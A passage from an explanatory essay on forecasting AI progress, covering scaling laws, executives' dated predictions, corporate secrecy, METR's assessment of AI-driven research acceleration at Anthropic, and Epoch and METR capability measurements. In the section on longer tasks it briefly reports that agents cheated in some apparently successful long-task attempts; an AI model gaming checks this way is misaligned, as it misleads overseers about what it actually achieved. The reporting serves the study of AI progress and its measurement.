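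*L* = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / *C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here *C* is training compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day and 1.88 for a thousand, which means the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 7% to 15%. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

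The improvement is slow but regular, so a company can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large one. Based on the same experiments, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model rather than more data. With a thousand times the compute, they would have used about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much data.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that this advice was wrong, and that parameters and data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 32 each in the same example. Their formula was

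*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the second term as the error from using a network of limited size and the third as the error from training it for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The constant, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

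DeepMind had already built Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training the smaller model would take only slightly more compute. DeepMind trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it outperformed Gopher on most tests and needed much less compute to run.

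Mistakes in this kind of forecast waste a company's computing power. Anyone who followed the 2020 advice on model size built models that were too large for their data, and a competitor who noticed could train a better model on the same chips. Few survey respondents or writers of timelines face such direct or quick consequences for their errors. But because the results are valuable to competitors, companies also have a reason to keep the data private. When Epoch AI researchers tried to replicate part of Hoffmann's analysis in 2024, they had to reconstruct the data from a chart in the paper. They found that the published formula fitted those data poorly and that its error margins were implausibly narrow.

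*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments can produce different slopes. A long extrapolation is therefore a real test of the law. OpenAI ran such a test with GPT-4, released in 2023. It fitted a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss on an internal codebase, and the prediction was very close.

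### Why loss does not give abilities or dates

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, but could not tell from that prediction what the model would be able to do. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and many tokens depend only on grammar or common phrases. A model can get much better at predicting the few tokens that require reasoning while the average hardly changes.

Many useful tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task on 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it will succeed on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. A gradual improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

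OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems fairly accurately, but it acknowledged that other abilities were harder to forecast. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Training after pretraining also makes it harder to forecast a model's capability from its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

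A scaling law relates loss to compute and contains no dates. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster would have to add a forecast of spending and efficiency, as Cotra did. The forecaster would also have to decide what loss corresponds to AGI, which no one has a reliable way to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

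### Executives' predictions

Company leaders have given dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it defined as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface available to a human worker, and work independently on tasks for hours, days or weeks. Anthropic gave no probability and showed no calculation. In the same submission it asked the government to tighten export controls on chips and to plan for 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027, so the date was part of an argument for policies it wanted.

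Other predictions are hard to score. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but did not specify whose code. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, as quoted by Futunn, put a 60% chance on recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. Stating a probability and a deadline makes a prediction easier to score, but a forecasting platform would also have required a test for when AI has begun to improve itself.

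Companies have reasons to predict rapid progress. An investor is more likely to fund an expensive data centre if they believe AI will soon do most office work, and a researcher may prefer to work for the company that seems closest to building such AI. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic had published unaudited figures on its own acceleration days after filing to go public. The company had a motive to exaggerate and the timing was suspicious, but neither shows that anyone did.

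The better argument for taking executives seriously is that they see models before anyone else. They also spend enormous sums on their beliefs. Spending is hard to fake, but it doesn't reveal a median forecast. Suppose a $10 billion project will bring in $200 billion if powerful AI arrives within three years, and nothing otherwise. The project is worth funding at any probability above 5%. An executive who thinks the chance is 15% would fund it, and so would one who thinks it is 80%. The first also has an incentive to sound as confident as the second when raising the money.

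Belief in scaling may also have come before the incentive to promote it. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown all worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which ended its summary by predicting that larger language models would perform better. They then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. People with that view were likely to start a company that depended on it, so selection could explain much of the difference between Anthropic's forecast dates and academics'. The founders also brought a method from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the two companies' agreement about scaling is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

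### Secrecy and staff contracts

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gave its formulas, constants and training details. Three years later, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute, citing competition and safety. It published a graph showing that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models, but the graph gave each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the method had worked, but they couldn't use the curve to forecast the next model.

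Contracts limited what former employees could say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the provision. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for freedom to raise concerns about risk. They argued that the companies held substantial private information about what their systems could do and had only weak obligations to share it.

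Confidentiality clauses keep evidence such as loss curves out of public forecasts, and a ban on criticism could silence the people best placed to dispute an executive's predicted date. There is no documented case of a contract changing a published forecast. Kokotajlo kept forecasting after he left OpenAI, but he no longer had access to its internal results.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published some of what OpenAI had withheld, including the log-perplexity (or loss) of a series of models on OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thought AI could conceivably bring a similar wave of advances in pretraining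 as soon as 2027.

Two days later METR published Cotra and Denain's analysis, which found a sevenfold acceleration. They had data on 13 models but left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Their first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and their second falls by 0.156 a year after that. The forecast depends on why the rate changed. If the newer rate continued, a model at 0.76 would have a successor in Pachocki's range within five to six months. At the older rate, it would take about three years or more.

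AI may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI fixed its problems, it could apply the delayed work and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. gw was not certain of this explanation but thought METR should have treated it as the default.

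The loss figures give this explanation some support. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as METR's first line falls in more than three years, and Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The apparent slow trend was therefore mostly one early improvement followed by a plateau.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, the older slope implies that OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew only about 1.6-fold a year, and the newer slope implies about 50-fold. The newer rate is close to Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold growth in compute and tenfold algorithmic progress, which multiply to 50. On this calculation, growth was unusually slow in the years before 2026. But the exponent came from a different kind of text, and the formula had no constant for irreducible loss, so the calculation can't rule out a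 contribution from AI.

The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that its body of test code was small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. Broader capability indexes, which combine many benchmark scores, do not show the same break. On 5 December, METR tentatively suggested that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output when answering, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

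Pachocki published the record partly to propose that companies agree on limits for loss and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

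Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much AI progress would slow if loss stopped falling. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss had risen 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considered far from certain, stopping the fall in loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

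### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Loss curves can show that progress has sped up, but not how much of the change is due to AI. To find out, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

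*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access as unprecedented. It included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

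METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR tried several ways of analysing the scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
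|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.4 is hard to reconcile with the main estimate. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic's models improved more before October 2025 than its index shows, and that the later acceleration was smaller.

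METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That percentage applies only to the increase in speed. If Anthropic's speed rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and without that contribution the speed would be 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% is much less certain than the doubling. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

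METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The report opens by stating that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

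Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is believable. Discoveries that make training more efficient are very valuable to competitors, and if they spread, every developer might move faster. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any detailed evidence of acceleration, including evidence that was embarrassing or hard to interpret. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that another analyst might have interpreted differently.

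### Comparison with Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had made its own assessment three months earlier, in a risk report of 14 August that covered the period to 15 July. The company kept its estimate of catastrophic risk from automated research at "low". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident than before, because the newest models were beginning to score so highly on its most concrete tests that further improvement hardly showed.

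This is compatible with METR's estimate because the two made different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's progress is 2 times what it was and would be 1.2 times without the newer contribution from AI, a ratio of about 1.7. That is below 2, as Anthropic had reported, though the true ratio is probably a little higher because AI already gave some help in the earlier period. METR's assessment also extended to late October, by which time Anthropic had better models.

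The private version of the risk report is more troubling. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from other figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold of 2.

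In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though this was her own reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's safety policy.

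METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found that the evidence in the report did not support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a negative one. In response to METR's review, Anthropic prepared changes to the report.

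### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can reanalyse the scores that METR was able to publish. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* and thought the data also fitted a large jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump and no later acceleration. The unreleased models are evidence against this, so private data changed what an analyst could reasonably conclude from the same index.

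They can also draw inferences from the figures that companies volunteer. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several economic models to the figure and concluded that AI had at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could produce. His calculation assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with the calculation.

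Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the research group Redwood Research, doubted a reported fourfold gain at Anthropic, if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. METR's earlier research had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Outside analysts can also underestimate the effect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

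Checking METR itself is harder. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. After this criticism appeared, METR's November assessment reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had published, which is some evidence of independence. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access. When Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and internal tools in October, it kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

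Competition may push companies to publish some of the remaining evidence. After OpenAI published its loss record, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin guessed that the unredacted METR assessment contained the same kind of data for Anthropic, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to release it. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve within days. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

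## Measurement nonprofits and trend extrapolation, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders can test an AI model once its developer releases it, even if the developer keeps its own results private. Two nonprofits that date from 2022 base their forecasting work on such measurements. Epoch AI grew out of a volunteer project, led by Jaime Sevilla, to record the size and training compute of machine-learning systems. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and became independent in 2023 under Beth Barnes.

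The measurement nonprofits track things that anyone with suitable data can check, such as how fast training compute grew last year or whether a new model can do a job that takes an engineer four hours. This avoids the estimate that gave Cotra the most trouble, which was how much compute transformative AI would need. No one could check in 2020 whether it needed 10<sup>31</sup> or 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. To get a date for AGI from the measurements, a forecaster still has to decide what level of compute or ability would be enough.

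### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's database lists models with their developers, release dates, sizes and training compute. Many developers don't publish the compute, so Epoch's staff estimate it. If they know a language model's numbers of parameters and training tokens, they can estimate the compute as six times the product of the two. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

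If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and running at a realistic 40% of that speed, would do about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a hundred days.

Sometimes neither method works well. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch combined guesses about the hardware with a comparison of the model's benchmark scores to those of other models. This is reasonable for filling a gap in a table, but using the figure to study how compute affects benchmark scores would be circular. Epoch labels its estimates by confidence, with the best likely to be within a factor of three and the most speculative within a factor of 30. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth.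 Such errors matter much less for a trend fitted to many models over a decade, unless most of the errors are in the same direction.

A maintained database can correct early results, such as the 3.4-month doubling time for training compute in OpenAI's "AI and Compute". In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 notable systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months before then. Over five years, compute grows a thousandfold if it doubles every six months and 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months. Epoch's current figure for leading language models, fivefold growth a year, is much closer to the six-month rate.

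### One scale for many benchmarks

Besides compute, which is an input, Epoch wanted to track what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single benchmark is poor for this because it can't distinguish a weak model from a very weak one when both score 0%, or a strong model from a very strong one when both score 100%. Models improve so fast that they spend little time between these extremes.

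Their solution is to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *α* of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 will score 12%, one at 150 will score 50%, and one at 160 will score 73%. Models at 200 and 210 will both score over 99%, so only a harder benchmark can separate them. As long as some models are tested on both benchmarks, the formula can put all the models on one scale.

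The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A single overall score doesn't show these differences, and it depends on which benchmarks people have chosen to build.

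Those choices also affect whether AI progress seems to be accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

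Epoch later tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One small organisation's tasks can't represent all office work, but the result shows that a model can lead the index and still fall short of an employer's standard.

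### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose a unit that is easier to explain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the AI takes.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input to a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

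Next, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. The project used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, except for 21 tasks whose times its researchers estimated. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR left those out of the average.

AI systems then tried each task about eight times. METR gave them tools for running code and scored every attempt as a success or failure. For each system, it fitted a curve of the same shape as the one in Epoch's index:

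*p* = *σ*(*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))

The probability that a system completes a task, *p*, depends on the time the task takes a human, *t*, and the system's time horizon, *h*. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. The slope *β* sets how sharply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6. At that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon should complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

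Time horizons are averages over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The final step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The models also became better at recovering from mistakes. A version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1.

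The researchers are more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time may still be right.

### From one hour to a working week

Extrapolating the trend takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow from *h*<sub>0</sub> to *h*<sub>1</sub> is

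*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>1</sub>/*h*<sub>0</sub>)

Going from one hour to a 40-hour week takes about 5.3 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 40). That is about 37 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 21 if each takes four.

| Target | Doublings from one hour | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, doubling every 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 21 | 12 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 5.3 | 37 | 21 |
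| 167 hours (a month) | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 11.0 | 77 | 44 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour when Anthropic released it in February 2025. From that starting point, the slower rate gives a week-long horizon in March 2028 and the faster one gives November 2026. This 16-month difference is larger than the effect of a large error in the starting point. If the true horizon in 2025 had been only six minutes, the date would be 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months at the faster rate.

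Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one month of work. New employees often begin to be useful after about a month, so they thought a system with that horizon might learn a job's background as a person does. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, but they noted that the faster trend since 2024 pointed to 2027 or even late 2026. The interval did not account for future changes in the trend or differences between the test tasks and real work, which they considered the main sources of uncertainty.

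The month-long target has the same role as the compute requirement in Cotra's model. METR can measure how quickly AI is approaching the target, but no measurement shows that a system that reached it would transform the economy.

With a slope of 0.6, a system's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which agrees with the factor of four to six that Kwa and colleagues measured. Reaching a week at 80% success would therefore take 16 months longer than reaching it at 50% at the slower rate, or nine months longer at the faster. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If the 50% horizon is one hour, the 99% horizon is about 52 seconds on that curve and 18 seconds on METR's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more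 very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### Longer tasks and wider intervals

By late 2025 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) therefore expanded the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

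| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks, so the original and revised task sets measure slightly different things. For someone extrapolating the trend since 2023, the revision alone would have shortened the predicted wait for any future milestone by a fifth.

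Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes in the new version, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Within weeks METR had a much longer and less certain estimate for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than 14 months of progress even at the faster rate.

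In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March, she thought it would be over 100 hours, if METR could still measure it. She didn't take METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. That left too few unsolved tasks to measure how much better the next model was.

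Analysis choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing five people on a 40-hour task would take 200 hours of skilled work, so a dozen such tasks would take about as much work as all the human attempts in the original paper. One partial solution is MirrorCode, a joint benchmark from METR and Epoch in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The copy can be checked against the original program. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers March to June, agents could already complete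 MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. METR also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, so people still have to inspect automatically scored results.

Cotra raised the more basic problem that longer horizons might eventually stop meaning much. One person has to hold a one-hour debugging job in their head, but a month-long software project usually divides into pieces that several people can do at once. If managers can divide every long project well enough, an AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might also manage projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. A colleague suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team rather than one person.

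METR published its next major revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The four-month extrapolation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have put the best models at almost exactly that horizon.

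Results on the judgement tasks were less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But people have to grade such work, and they may disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

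### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR publishes its data and code, so critics can test its method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

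ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the human times for long tasks would be too short, recent horizons would be too low, and the real trend would be faster than METR reported.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the difficulty of tasks for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time they take humans. It hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could make growth look too fast in the period when models were crossing the flat region, roughly from GPT-4 to early 2025. It doesn't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both had horizons above 30 minutes, and the estimates in version 1.1 imply a doubling about every 113 days between their releases.

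Another complaint is that companies train on the same kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original collection had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. A developer could buy training data for these, and solving one or two more tasks would raise its model's horizon significantly. The post argues that METR measures the skills companies most want to improve, so the trend may not extend to other skills. It doesn't accuse companies of targeting the graph.

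METR responded to the criticism that its work was too narrow by estimating horizons for other subjects from existing benchmarks. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The evidence is rougher than for software. Where only an overall score was available, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6, the same as in its own tasks. It also left out benchmarks on which task length had little effect on success, so the method could only confirm a trend in subjects where the time humans take is a meaningful measure of difficulty.

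### The link to real work

To check whether their tasks were too tidy, Kwa and colleagues at METR scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays AI's progress by a roughly constant amount instead of stopping it, although even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

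METR also gave models some of its own programming jobs. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the code's maintainers, and AI performance matched the predictions based on the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer. A job that takes an experienced maintainer one hour might count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale. The fitted curve would give a system with a one-hour horizon only an 8% to 20% chance of completing such a job.

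In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is now much larger. He used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real task that their models complete 80% of the time. His central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's models and 9 minutes for Google's. He also extrapolated the METR graph and Epoch's index to 1 September and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one. When he compared the same models, the ratios were 33 and 41.

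Some of this gap may come from how time is measured. If the companies used their own experienced staff as the standard, the difference between maintainers and contractors could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Impossible requests would also have a large effect at 80% success. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80%. Naam also compared real work with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurement. But he found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend on the graph, and a constant difference in measurement can't explain that. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but this kind of evidence could show that METR's doubling time is wrong for ordinary work.

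METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and have no automatic measure of success. It later found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

### The developer trial

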